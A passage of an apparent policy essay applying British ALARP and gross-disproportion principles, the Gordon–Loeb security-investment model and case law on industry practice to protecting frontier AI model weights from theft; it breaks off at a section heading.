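The uncertainty about the risk itself is usually even larger. HSE warned in its circular on hazardous installations that estimates of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Suppose the chemical company in HSE's example rejects a £500,000 measure because the ratio is 61. If the true chance of an explosion is 1 in 10,000 a year rather than 1 in 100,000, the ratio is 6.1 and the company should have paid for the measure.

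Under HSE's 2004 checklist, a ratio slightly above D is therefore not enough to reject a measure. If an input could be wrong by a factor of 3, and the company has not already used the most cautious value, then a ratio less than 3 times D is not a compelling reason to refuse. With D at 10, the ratio would have to reach 30. By that standard, even rejecting UKOPA's thicker pipe, which has a ratio of 24.9, would be doubtful unless the operator had already made cautious assumptions.

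This rule would make it hard for an AI developer to use a calculation to avoid an expensive control. If honest estimates of the chance of theft differ by a factor of 10, then with a D of 10 the cost has to be about 100 times the central estimate of the benefit before the developer can convincingly justify refusal on the numbers alone. A developer that wants to rely on a lower ratio has to narrow the uncertainty first.

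### Two limits on the calculation

HSE does not let a company rely on the ratio alone, stating in its principles that a cost-benefit analysis "cannot form the sole argument of an ALARP decision". ONR agrees, and wants the company to explain in words what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it should not do so. HSE thinks a simple comparison of costs and benefits is enough for many decisions, and ONR says that most cases need no formal calculation.

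The reasons are partly practical. The ratio can look precise even when it depends on a guess about an event that has never happened. With a written argument, an inspector can at least see which engineering claims the company is making and ask a specialist about them.

Rushton notes that novel situations usually need numbers because engineers have no established practice to follow. Weight security is novel in many respects, so it is among the problems where a calculation is most useful but least reliable. UKOPA's guide, following the Irish regulator, recommends falling back on the precautionary principle when a company cannot estimate a measure's benefit with enough certainty to judge whether the measure is reasonably practicable. Under that principle, a lack of certainty is not a sufficient reason for doing nothing.

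HSE also does not let a company use a cost-benefit analysis to undermine relevant good practice, meaning the controls that a regulator accepts as normally sufficient for a given kind of risk. The company has to put those controls in place first, and the calculation applies only to further measures. It may substitute an alternative only if it can show "unequivocally", in the words of the 2004 checklist, that the alternative is at least as effective. A calculation also cannot justify poor engineering, an intolerable risk or a breach of another legal duty.

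This second limit gives the regulator a good deal of power, because once it classes a control as good practice, a company can hardly object to the cost. A company with a ratio of 50 for a control would have a strong case against it if it were optional, but almost none if the regulator already expected it of everyone.

### Reverse ALARP

Companies sometimes try to use the calculation to justify removing protection they already have. Suppose a gas detector fails on an oil platform with three years left to operate. The operator calculates that a replacement would cost far more than the value of the harm it could prevent in that time, and proposes to leave the detector broken. *Guidance on Risk Related Decision Making* (2014), from the offshore industry's trade body, Oil & Gas UK, calls this reverse ALARP and rejects it. Its reasoning is that the operator installed the detector in the first place,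 so good practice must require the operator to repair or replace it.

Regulators are also reluctant to let existing controls be removed. ORR will not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the sole justification for removing one. HSE's withdrawn circular on hazardous installations said relaxing controls would be exceptional, and gave as examples new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than thought, or a large fall in the number of people at risk. Oil & Gas UK allows an operator to leave out a measure if the original reason for it has changed, for instance because the hazard is gone.

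The rule has drawbacks, but the alternative is probably worse. Two identical platforms with identical risks could have different duties merely because one already has a detector. A company that installs a control out of excessive caution may also find it difficult to remove, which gives it a reason not to install it. But the remaining benefit of each safeguard falls as a plant nears the end of its life, so without the rule an operator could recalculate and remove its protections one by one while the hazard stayed the same.

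ONR allows a short remaining life to count against adding a new measure. It may accept that an old facility need not make an improvement if its closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years. By analogy, a developer about to retire a model might reasonably argue against building a new air-gapped cluster for it. It could not use the retirement date to drop the two-party authorisation it already requires for access to the weights, because retirement makes the weights no harder to copy and a thief could keep using them. The developer could relax that control once it had deleted the weights, or perhaps once equally capable models were freely available.

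## How the test differs from economic models of security spending

Economists who study computer security also weigh cost against risk, but their models usually have no disproportion factor. Under these models, a company should keep spending as long as each extra pound prevents at least a pound of expected loss. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the best-known model, whose main result is that a company should spend at most about 37% of the loss it expects. A gross disproportion test with a factor of 10 raises that limit tenfold.

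### The Gordon–Loeb model

The model covers one set of information over one period. Someone attacks with probability t, and a successful attack costs the company λ. Gordon and Loeb multiply these to get L. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds if the company adds no further security, so the expected loss is vL. For example, if a breach would cost £800 million and there is a 50% chance of an attack, L is £400 million. If half of attacks would succeed, v is 0.5 and the expected loss is £200 million.

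The company can spend an amount z to lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Gordon and Loeb write the new chance as S(z,v), and one of the two forms they study is

S(z,v) = v / (αz + 1)^β

where α and β measure how much protection the money buys. Let β be 1 and α be 0.1 per million pounds. The first £10 million then cuts the chance of success from 50% to 25%. Halving it again takes another £20 million, and halving it a third time takes £40 million more.

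The company wants the lowest total of spending and remaining expected loss, z + S(z,v)L. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best level of spending:

z* = [(vβαL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

In the example, vβαL is 20, whose square root is about 4.47, so the company should spend about £35 million. That leaves £45 million of expected loss. Spending more would reduce this further, but each additional pound would prevent less than a pound of expected loss.

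Gordon and Loeb proved that for this form of S, and for a second form, S(z,v) = v^(αz+1), the best level of spending is always below vL/e, or about 37% of the expected loss. It is often much lower. When β is 1, it cannot exceed 25% of the expected loss, and in the example it is about 17%.

### Where the 37% limit fails

The Gordon-Loeb model is still a common starting point. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends it to attacks that come in bursts, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies its spending limit to companies that run AI agents. The second paper advises them to spend no more than a third of the expected harm on controls and calls anything above that over-insuring, but the mathematics doesn't support such a firm rule.

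Gordon and Loeb left open whether the limit holds for other forms of S. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, showed that it does not. His counterexample is a threat that a company can remove completely by spending a fixed amount b, with

S(z,v) = v(1 − z/b)^k

for spending below b. When k is just above 2, the best level of spending can come close to 50% of the expected loss, and a small change to the tail of the curve makes it satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. If Willemson drops one technical condition, about the smoothness of the curve, k can approach 1 and the share can approach 100%. The curve is then almost a straight line. With an expected loss of £200 million, each pound could prevent slightly more than a pound of loss almost until the threat was gone, so the company should spend nearly £200 million.

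Willemson credits the first counterexamples to Kjell Hausken, who departed further from the original assumptions. One of Hausken's curves is logistic, or S-shaped, so the first spending achieves little and the benefits come with later spending.

Many real controls are closer to all-or-nothing than to the smooth curve in the example, since a partial air gap gives little protection. Gordon and Loeb assumed that the company already has some security in place and that adding more involves no fixed cost. They note that a fixed cost of F would raise total spending, as a share of expected loss, by F/vL, and that if F were large enough, spending nothing would be better.

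The model also treats the chance of an attack as fixed, whatever the company does. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) instead models an attacker who also decides how much to invest, and finds that a defender may rationally spend up to the full loss from a breach. Gordon and Loeb mention an exception that matters for AI developers. If every employee with access counts as a threat, restricting access reduces the number of threats as well as the chance that each succeeds.

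A more basic problem is that Gordon and Loeb did not intend the model for national assets or catastrophic losses. They assumed a risk-neutral company, meaning one that cares only about the average outcome. They thought this assumption unrealistic for immense losses and expected a risk-averse company to spend more. For this reason, their analysis may well not cover the weights of a frontier model. It still makes sense to compare the cost of each further security step with the harm it prevents, but there is little reason to rely on the 37% limit.

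### Adding the disproportion factor

Under the gross disproportion test, a company has to keep going after a pound stops preventing a pound of harm. With a disproportion factor of D, it may stop only when an extra pound prevents less than 1/D pounds. This is the same as choosing z to minimise

z + D × S(z,v) × L

Since D and L appear only as a product, the problem is identical to Gordon and Loeb's with a loss of D·L in place of L. Their formula for z* holds with that substitution, and the limit on z* becomes D/e times vL.

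If D is 10, the limit is about 3.7 times the expected loss. Spending more than the expected loss is never optimal in an ordinary economic model, because a company cannot prevent more harm than it expects. The gross disproportion test can in principle require such spending once D is above e, or about 2.7.

In the example, raising D from 1 to 10 increases the best level of spending from £35 million to about £131 million and lowers the remaining expected harm from £45 million to £14 million. Spending rises less than fourfold because each further reduction in risk costs more than the one before. The additional £97 million prevents only £31 million of harm. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, that is a net loss of £66 million, and anyone who defends the factor has to explain what people get in return.

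These figures depend on judging each step separately. If a regulator treated the whole security programme as a single measure, a D of 10 could justify spending up to £1,990 million, because the large gains from the first few million would offset the almost worthless spending at the end. A developer could exploit the same weakness by bundling a cheap, effective control with an extravagant one and rejecting both as grossly disproportionate.

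The factor also changes which information is worth protecting. In Gordon and Loeb's second form of S, very exposed information is so expensive to protect that a company may do better to spend nothing on it. In their example, with a potential loss of $400,000, spending makes sense only if v is between roughly 10% and 70%. With a D of 10, the range widens to between about 0.5% and 97%. A company that argued its weights were too exposed to be worth defending would therefore rarely succeed under the test, and a regulator might well ask it to justify holding them.

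### Counting harm to outsiders

Companies ignore the harm they do to others, which is a good reason to count that harm. It does not justify multiplying the harm by a high disproportion factor, though people sometimes defend one on these grounds.

The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) explains that cyberattacks on a company also impose costs on outsiders, so the company can rationally spend less on security than would be best for society. Ordinary social cost-benefit analysis already corrects for this by adding up everyone's losses. In the Gordon–Loeb model, L becomes the company's loss plus outsiders' losses, and the 37% limit applies to the total.

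Suppose the company would bear only £80 million of the £400 million harm in the example, mostly as lost sales, and the public would bear the other £320 million. The result depends on which harm is counted and whether it is multiplied by D.

| What the company weighs | Spending | Total expected harm left |
|---|---|---|
| Its own loss only | £10m | £100m |
| Everyone's loss, with no factor | £35m | £45m |
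| Its own loss, plus 10 times the loss to outsiders | £118m | £16m |
| 10 times everyone's loss | £131m | £14m |

Moving from the first row to the second requires no special concern for safety, and an economist who rejects gross disproportion would still insist on it. The disproportion factor accounts only for the increase beyond the second row.

A disproportion factor is easily confused with a correction for losses that fall on other people. In this example the company bears a fifth of the total loss, so multiplying its own loss by 5 leads to the same spending as counting everyone's loss once. The factor of 5 would look like a generous safety margin, but it would only make up for leaving out other people's losses. Replacing gross disproportion with proportionality, as the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce proposed, would bring the disproportion factor, D, down towards 1, but a company would still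 have to count the public's losses.

The third row is closest to British practice. HSE subtracts the dutyholder's own savings, such as the avoided cost of replacing a damaged plant, from the cost of the measure and compares what remains with the safety benefit, so the factor doesn't multiply the company's own loss. This makes little difference if the public would bear most of the harm from stolen weights.

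### The arguments for a factor above 1

The think tank Policy Exchange objects that ALARP makes the builders of nuclear plants abandon straightforward cost-benefit analysis for ratios of 10:1 and 2:1. This describes the arithmetic fairly, but the arithmetic is rare in practice. *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation* (Radov, Spackman and Koenig, 2016), a review of ONR's work that ONR commissioned from the consultancy NERA, reports only one case from its interviews in which anyone had used such a factor. The review covered nuclear safety but not nuclear security, though its economic arguments apply to both.

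Supporters of a factor can argue that estimates of expected harm tend to be too low because analysts leave out effects they cannot price. Radov and colleagues give the example of COCO-2, a model of nuclear accident costs that left out the effects on the nuclear industry and on future energy policy.

Estimates can also rest on very little evidence. Langdalen (2020) argues in *Contributions to risk management*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Stavanger, that an expected value does not reflect the strength of the knowledge behind it. A probability of 1 in 1,000 gives the same expected value whether it comes from decades of records or from a guess. This may not matter for a company with many small projects, since good and bad luck roughly cancel out, as they do in a portfolio of shares. However, the errors won't cancel out if the same company procedures produced all the estimates, and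 a single loss may be large enough to matter.

The obvious objection is that the company should correct the estimate itself, for example by adding £50 million if the analysis omits £50 million of harm. HSE already expects cautious assumptions, so a company that uses them and then multiplies by 10 counts the same uncertainty twice. A fixed factor of 10 is also too large for an estimate that is half the true figure and too small for one that is a hundredth of it. Because D rises with the level of risk, a high risk that engineers understand well gets a larger correction than a low risk that they hardly understand. Uncertainty therefore justifies some margin, but not the one that regulators use.

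On moral grounds, a company that profits from a dangerous activity should perhaps have to spend more than £1 to prevent £1 of harm to a stranger, because the stranger never agreed to the risk and may get nothing from the activity. This would clearly apply to stolen weights, since the victims could be people in other countries who had never used the model.

This argument has some force, but it doesn't fit the Sizewell factors well. Workers choose their jobs and are paid for them, while neighbours may have had no say, so a factor based on consent should always be higher for the public. But the Sizewell factor for workers can be higher than the one for low risks to the public. A factor based on consent could also count consent twice if the money value of the harm already reflects people's greater dislike of risks they did not choose. Radov and colleagues accept that people may value some kinds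 of risk differently, but find it unclear how these differences relate to gross disproportion. They would like regulators to discuss these differences openly, and think a general appeal to gross disproportion prevents this.

Others worry that comparing expected values gives too little weight to catastrophes. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 1,000 deaths and a certainty of one death have the same expected value, yet many people think the first deserves more precaution because it could destroy a community or an industry. Gordon and Loeb exclude catastrophic losses from their model, which lends this view some support.

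A constant multiplier, D, is an odd way to express a fear of catastrophe, because it raises the value of preventing a common minor injury by the same factor as the value of preventing a disaster. A regulator could address that fear more directly by giving extra weight to deaths that occur together. Regulators can also set a higher D for catastrophes, though that may count severity twice.

Extreme cases cause a different problem. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on the use of safety cases for frontier AI, notes that a risk's severity seems infinite if there is even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe. It suggests that ALARP eases this difficulty, because a developer may go ahead once further reductions would be grossly disproportionate. But if the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of any measure that makes it slightly less likely, and no finite cost is disproportionate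 to an infinite benefit. A developer would have to give the catastrophe a finite value or decide by some means other than the ratio of cost to benefit.

### What else the money could buy

The main economic objection to all three arguments is that money spent on a measure with a poor ratio cannot be spent on a better one. Radov and colleagues point out that public bodies pay for much of Britain's nuclear clean-up, and that the same money could improve health through the National Health Service. They think even a factor of 2 for very low, well-understood risks would look like bad practice in other public services, particularly where the money could save lives elsewhere.

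This objection is weaker for a private AI developer, since money it saves on security will not go to hospitals but might go to shareholders or to training a larger model. The objection is somewhat stronger if the money would otherwise pay for other safety work, because time and attention spent on one expensive control may delay several cheaper ones. When all the measures have the same D, the factor affects only the point at which the company may stop adding them, because multiplying every benefit by the same number doesn't change how the measures rank.

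Radov and colleagues also argue that multiplying the modern value of preventing a death could demand far more than Lord Justice Asquith had in mind when he wrote of gross disproportion in 1949. There was no official money value for preventing a death at that time. They cite a calculation that the British figure for 2009, £1.59 million, was about 60 times the compensation Mrs Edwards received, adjusted for inflation. A measure that is merely proportionate by modern values might therefore have seemed grossly disproportionate in 1949.

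The figure of 60 probably overstates the point, because compensation to a widow differs from the value of preventing a death. Courts did not try to estimate what people would pay to avoid a small risk of dying. But it does seem right that modern valuations of the benefit already include much of society's concern for safety, before anyone applies a factor.

### Can the two approaches agree?

According to *ALARP and CBA all in the same game* (2015), ALARP and cost-benefit analysis seem to lie at opposite extremes, with ALARP the more qualitative and holistic. In *ALARP*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) try to resolve a conflict between the two that they regard as only apparent. They attribute the demand for gross disproportion to how some regulators interpret ALARP, and ask what the principle itself can reasonably require. This leaves room for an interpretation closer to cost-benefit analysis.

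Jones-Lee and Aven list uncertainty among their paper's themes, and it offers one way to reconcile the test with economic models. Suppose an analyst's middle estimate of a measure's benefit is £1 million, with a 5% chance that the true figure is above £10 million. A company that refuses the measure only if it costs more than £10 million can be at least 95% sure, when it refuses, that the benefit is less than the cost. On this reading, the factor of 10 is a standard of proof, which suits a law that makes the employer prove its case.

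A careful cost-benefit analysis would average all the possible benefits instead of using the middle estimate, and the few very large ones would pull the average up. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average in this example is about £2.7 million. Ordinary economics therefore supports multiplying the middle estimate by almost 3, even without a special preference for safety. A factor of 10 needs a further reason, such as a dislike of catastrophe or a belief that companies should bear the cost of uncertainty.

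Radov and colleagues reached similar conclusions. They thought a factor of 2 might be an appropriate margin for uncertainty, though hardly a "gross" disproportion, and found it reasonable to demand more as a risk approaches the intolerable region. They mostly objected to telling inspectors and companies that safety spending ought to be disproportionate. They expected that a proportionality test that counted all the relevant benefits to society would produce very similar results in most cases.

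Uncertainty can also be handled entirely outside the multiplier. Abrahamsen, Selvik and Abrahamsen (2017), in *A note on the layered approach for implementing ALARP*, discuss a procedure that starts with a crude analysis, moves to a more detailed one, and then assesses other issues, including uncertainties. A developer following it could report that an air-gapped cluster costs four times its estimated benefit, and then explain separately how little anyone knows about the chance of theft. Inspectors could then see assumptions that a single ratio would hide, but they might weigh the same doubts differently.

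Langdalen thinks no single rule strikes the right balance in every case. Expected values work well when there are many small, well-understood risks, and too much caution wastes resources and discourages innovation. But sometimes a regulator should simply require a precaution. His example is an offshore drilling rig, which must be able to evacuate everyone by lifeboat even if all the boats at one station are lost. The operator must provide the extra boats even if a calculation shows they lose money. Radov and colleagues found that ONR's inspectors mostly work this way too, checking a site against codes, standards and accepted good practice, and leaving the company to raise the question of cost.

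## Good practice as the minimum before costs are weighed

Relevant good practice is the minimum that must be met before costs are weighed. Inspectors at a nuclear site can identify it from decades of codes and standards, but there is much less to draw on for model weights.

### What each word means

ONR defines each word of the phrase separately. A "practice" can be a piece of equipment, an administrative arrangement such as a training programme, or a method of analysing risk. For model weights, a practice could therefore be the hardware that stores them, a rule about who approves a copy, or the way a developer estimates the chance of theft.

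A practice is "good" if a company that adopts it will normally have reduced the risk to ALARP. ONR tells inspectors that they should not normally consider best practice. If one developer built the most secure cluster in the world, its rivals would not have to copy it for that reason alone.

"Relevant" means that the practice suits the circumstances. Inspectors have to consider where the practice comes from, which legal duty it serves, and what constraints the site is under. A bank's rules for guarding its encryption keys may be excellent but suit model weights badly, because staff need to run experiments on the weights all day, which isn't true of the keys.

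Relevant good practice is a regulatory policy that no statute mentions. A company may therefore depart from it if the alternative protects people at least as well, though the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a court to find the regulator's view persuasive.

Good practice also changes as people learn more about a hazard or invent better controls. ONR compares old plants with modern standards, even those that did not exist when the plants were built. If a full upgrade is not reasonably practicable, ONR expects the company to consider a partial one. By analogy, a developer could not justify a cluster's security merely by showing that it met the standards of two years ago.

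### Where good practice comes from

ONR ranks the sources of good practice by how much weight they would probably carry in court:

1. Approved Codes of Practice, which a regulator formally approves under the 1974 Act or the Energy Act 2013
2. guidance that the regulator itself publishes
3. other written sources, such as guidance from government departments, standards bodies, industry bodies and professional institutes
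4. unwritten practices that are well established across an industry

Approved codes come first because of their legal status under section 17 of the 1974 Act. If a prosecutor proves that a company did not follow a relevant part of a code, the court treats the breach as proved unless the company shows that it complied with the law in some other way.

The concept of good practice works least well for novel risks, where ONR says it is usually only a starting point and the company must make a more detailed case of its own. Frontier AI is novel, but companies have dealt with many of the threats to model weights, such as stolen passwords, malicious software and disloyal employees, for decades. ONR also says the concept can apply to security duties as well as safety ones, so applying it to theft is a smaller extension than applying the gross disproportion test itself.

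### Candidates for model weights

No regulator is known to have approved a code or published guidance on reducing the risk of weight theft to ALARP. The available documents therefore belong in the lower half of ONR's ranking at best.

In RAND's 2024 report on weight security, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues give a benchmark of measures for each security level. They urge developers to cut the number of people with access, keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, and run a programme against insider threats. They do not recommend a particular level, so an inspector could use the report to determine what measures are needed to stop a criminal gang, but not whether stopping a gang is enough.

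RAND's 2026 guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, is closer to an ordinary checklist. Its main text highlights six controls for model weights. Two restrict access to authorised people, one keeps the weights on secure servers instead of local devices, and three concern encryption. The full table has 19 controls. It adds measures such as guards and badge systems, separate network segments for the systems that process weights, and storage isolated from outside access, but it has no two-person rule.

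In the guide, RAND matches each control to kinds of attack, such as model theft or tampering through a supplier, but does not say how capable an attacker the control should stop. This matters because encryption, for example, may stop a burglar who steals a disk but does little against an intelligence service that has recruited an engineer with access to the key. Some entries are fairly generic. RAND recommends regular backups partly as protection against theft, although each backup is another copy to guard.

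The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers similar ground with more official backing. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published it in 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template by a research organisation that evaluates AI models, draws on the code's main measures: encrypting unreleased weights, limiting unmonitored internal access to them, and protecting against insiders. The code lets each company specify which attackers it defends against, but these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. It exempts any model less capable than one that people can already download, which is sensible because a thief would gain little from it.

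A British regulator could accept most of the EU code's individual measures as good practice, because they are fairly ordinary, but it could not simply adopt the code's overall standard. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, and METR quotes the code's definition of that term as something that "goes beyond best practice". The British test requires less than best practice.

METR's template also shows how a code could tie security to what a model can do. In one example, a developer must meet RAND's SL3 goal before it builds a model with a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. The EU code does not prescribe this threshold, and METR warns that the measures in its examples may not be sufficient.

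Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Under its 13 principles, which cover all kinds of AI systems, developers should assess threats, keep track of their models and data, and control access to them. The code does not specify how capable an attacker a frontier developer must be able to stop. It probably deserves a British court's attention more than the other documents do, because it is guidance from a government department, but it contains little on protecting model weights specifically.

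Industry bodies can also supply good practice. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells companies that train models to commission an assessment at least once a year from assessors independent of the teams that build and run the systems. An assessor with access to internal systems would also answer Anthropic's complaint about RAND's rating.

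The SL5 Task Force has been drafting a standard for RAND's highest security level. Such a standard is valuable as a research target, but under ONR's distinction between good and best practice, it could hardly serve as the legal minimum while developers are still struggling to reach SL3.

ONR discourages companies from mixing standards when a single authoritative one covers everything. Weight security has no such standard, so an inspector would have to assemble a minimum from several documents. These documents recommend the same basics: knowing where the weights are, encrypting them and restricting who can access them. They differ much more on which attackers these measures should stop.

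### What Anthropic does

Documents of this kind show what people recommend. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* is one of the more detailed public accounts of what a leading developer actually does, and it describes ten notable controls on the company's more sensitive models.

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Outbound data limits | Slow down the copying of very large files and make it easier to detect |
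| Two-person approval | Requires a second employee to approve a request for access to weights |
| Approved software only | Blocks any other program from running on employees' devices |
| Hardware security keys | Make employees log in with a physical token that fake login pages cannot exploit |
| Approved devices only | Keep all other devices from logging in to systems that hold weights |
| Cloud storage restrictions | Prevent anyone from saving weights outside Anthropic's secured storage |
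| Short login sessions | Make holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour |
| Network segmentation | Stops an intruder moving easily from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one |
| Central monitoring | Collects activity logs in one place and flags unusual patterns |
| Network location checks | Reject sensitive operations from unapproved networks, even with valid credentials |

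Security staff at a large bank would recognise most of this list. Four of the ten controls (security keys, approved devices, short sessions and location checks) deal mainly with an outsider who has stolen an employee's login details. Anthropic has tried to align its programme broadly with established frameworks such as ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. ONR includes international standards among its written sources of good practice, so a regulator would not have to invent good practice in these areas.

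The list is weaker against employees. Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers it aims to stop, and it defines them broadly as any insiders who have continuing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. This definition depends on access rather than skill, so it includes the people best placed to steal the weights. Two-person approval makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic does not claim that its controls as a whole would stop them.

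Anthropic's list also isn't meant to stop about ten non-state groups that have the resources of a state and can develop new attacks. The list therefore cannot be good practice for stopping these attackers, since even Anthropic doesn't claim that it is. Stating this limit is honest, as it was with insiders, and it's better for a company to publish such limits than to hide them.

Anthropic's earlier safety policies listed required controls, but the company dropped the lists because it found them too rigid. Companies have good reasons to want flexibility, but a list is more useful to a regulator, because an inspector can check whether a control is in place far more easily than whether overall security is strong enough.

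### Whether a whole industry can fall short

ONR counts a practice as good only if following it would reduce the risk to ALARP, and a whole industry can follow a practice that does not. If a foreign state could steal a developer's weights, it would therefore be a poor defence for the developer to say that its rivals were no better protected. Well-established practice is also the weakest of ONR's four sources of good practice, and the regulator decides what counts as good practice, subject to the courts.

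Judges have dealt with this problem mostly in negligence claims, where the injured person must prove that the employer acted unreasonably. In *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968), Mr Justice Swanwick said that an employer may follow a recognised and general practice that others have followed for a substantial period without mishap, unless common sense or newer knowledge shows that it is clearly bad. Weight security practice would have trouble meeting those conditions, because the industry is only a few years old, RAND has already counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and developers describe the weakness in their own reports.

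*Thompson v Smiths Shiprepairers* (1984) is closer to the hard case, because most British shipyards had neglected a known danger, letting noise damage their workers' hearing for decades. Mr Justice Mustill held that an employer cannot excuse itself by proving that other employers were just as negligent, and found the yards liable from 1963, by which time suitable ear protection was available. He was more forgiving about the earlier years, because he thought a court should be slow to blame an employer for not "ploughing a lone furrow".

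The best-known statement of the principle is in an American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their barges in a storm that they could have avoided if they had carried working radios to receive the weather forecast. Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable even though most tug owners did not supply radios. He wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new devices and that the courts must ultimately decide what is required. The decision does not bind British courts, but it fits well with Mustill's.

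AI developers could argue that they should not have to act alone. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sets out recommendations for the whole industry but states that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. That is a fair point about voluntary promises, since a company that slows itself down may lose ground to a less careful rival. It is a much weaker reply to a regulator, which could impose the same duty on every developer it oversees, though it would keep some force where the rivals are abroad.

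A better defence is that developers cannot buy protection against states. The shipyards could have bought ear protectors and the tug owner could have bought radios, both at modest cost, but no supplier sells SL4. Some of what a developer needs may also be outside its control. Rosen, the former White House official, argued in comments reported by Mehta that AI companies would benefit from the government's classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. It would be hard to blame a company for lacking intelligence that the government had not shared.

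This defence covers the level as a whole, not each control that contributes to it. A developer that can't reach SL4 may still be able to halve the number of people who can copy its weights. Each of the court cases concerned a particular precaution that an employer could have taken and didn't. A regulator following these cases would ask of each control whether developers could adopt it now, instead of asking why nobody has reached SL4.

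AI Lab Watch, a commentator's site that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, reports that Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security around SL4 for models that can do AI research with almost no human involvement. It criticises the framework because these are only recommendations, with no details that would make them credible. The recommendation cannot make SL4 the minimum because it is not evidence of actual practice, but it does make it harder for a company to argue later that such security would have been excessive.

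Anthropic's plans are similarly non-binding. Its public roadmap included a goal of launching "moonshot" research projects to reach unprecedented levels of security, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that these were not hard commitments. Anthropic had launched the projects by April 2026. If one of them produces a working control that other developers can adopt, the standard of good practice could rise quite quickly, because the industry would then be lagging behind an available control.

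Swanwick said that an employer who knows more than average about a risk may have to take more than the average precautions, and the court in *Baker* held the two larger firms liable on that reasoning. Frontier developers would have trouble arguing that it doesn't apply to them. Faisal reports that Neuberger sees a mismatch between what they say about risk and what they spend on security.

Following common practice does not excuse a developer that could reasonably do more, but a regulator cannot call SL4 good practice when nobody has adopted it. The regulator therefore has to use the gross disproportion test to decide which protections against states are required. Under that test, the developer must show why the cost of each further control would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

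### Which controls a regulator could require now

Restricting access to weights has the strongest support of the three controls. Both RAND documents and the EU code call for it, the British code has a more general version, and no developer seriously argues that every employee should be able to copy the weights. A regulator could treat basic limits as good practice today and refuse to consider arguments about their cost. But the documents do not specify how small the group with access should be. A rule that shut out researchers who use the weights in their daily work would go well beyond what the documents jointly support, and a developer would be entitled to have the cost of that rule weighed.

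The case for two-person approval is good but weaker. Anthropic's rule shows that a leading developer can require it, but RAND's 2026 guide omits it, and one company's practice does not bind the others. A regulator could strengthen the case by naming two-person approval in its own guidance, the second-strongest source of good practice in ONR's ranking. Until then, it could probably use the rule against reverse ALARP to insist that Anthropic keep the control, and ask other developers to show that they have something equally effective. Requiring two people for every sensitive action, including routine research, would be a separate measure without such support.

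A regulator could not yet require air-gapped clusters as good practice. RAND treats complete isolation as a long-term project, and the isolated storage in its 2026 guide is a much smaller step than cutting a whole research cluster off from outside networks. The nearest precedent is Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, which Anthropic provides through Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds to users with security clearances on accredited networks. Claude Gov shows that a frontier company can supply a model inside a closed environment. But its few users are running a finished model, not training the next one, so this good practice has limited relevance to research clusters. A regulator could insist on network segmentation, which Anthropic and RAND's guide both include, but would have to justify a full air gap by comparing its cost with the harm it would prevent.

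## Putting a money value on the harm that weight theft could cause

A developer that wants to refuse an expensive control has to estimate how much harm the control would prevent. For an explosion at a chemical plant, engineers can at least count the people living within range of the blast. Weight theft injures nobody directly, so the harm depends on what someone later does with the weights.

Analysts can trace the harm from the theft, to how the thief or a buyer uses the model, to the damage that follows, and then put a money value on that damage. To get the expected harm from one theft, they multiply the chance that it leads to each kind of damage by the value of that damage, then add up the results. They estimate the chance of the theft separately, because security controls change that chance. The estimate of harm includes only damage that would not have happened without the theft. If a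 gang could have robbed the same companies with a free model, its use of a stolen one adds nothing to the harm.

The path from theft to harm depends on who steals the weights. An intelligence service is the attacker most likely to get past good security, but it has little reason to start a pandemic that would reach its own citizens. A group that wants mass deaths would find the weights more useful for that purpose but probably could not steal them. The worst outcomes therefore mostly depend on the weights changing hands again, through a sale, a leak or a second theft from the first thief. A state itself is more likely to use the weights for espionage, for sabotage or to build a competing model faster.

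### Harm to the public and losses to the developer

Theft would also hurt the developer, mainly through lost customers. HSE subtracts the money a control saves a company from the control's cost, so the developer has to estimate these losses separately from the harm to the public.

Suppose a control costs £300 million and prevents £100 million of expected commercial loss and £25 million of expected harm to the public. The net cost is £200 million, which is 8 times the public benefit, so with a D of 10 the developer has to install the control. If the developer ignored the commercial loss prevented, the ratio would be 12 and it could refuse. If it instead counted that amount as a benefit, the ratio would fall to 2.4, which would make the control look much better for public safety than it is.

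This treatment seems right, since a company may risk its own money but not other people's lives. But a developer that wants to avoid a control then has a reason to understate what theft would cost it. A regulator could check the developer's figure against what it tells investors its models are worth.

HSE counts the avoided cost of evacuations, food bans and restrictions on land use as benefits to the public, along with avoided deaths and injuries. For a pandemic, the equivalent would be the avoided cost of quarantines and closed schools. It is less clear whether to count purely financial losses. The 1974 Act protects health and safety, so a strict analogy would leave out the money that a bank loses to a hacker with a stolen model. A regulator writing a rule for AI would probably want to include such losses, because they are some of the most likely damage.

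### The value of preventing a fatality

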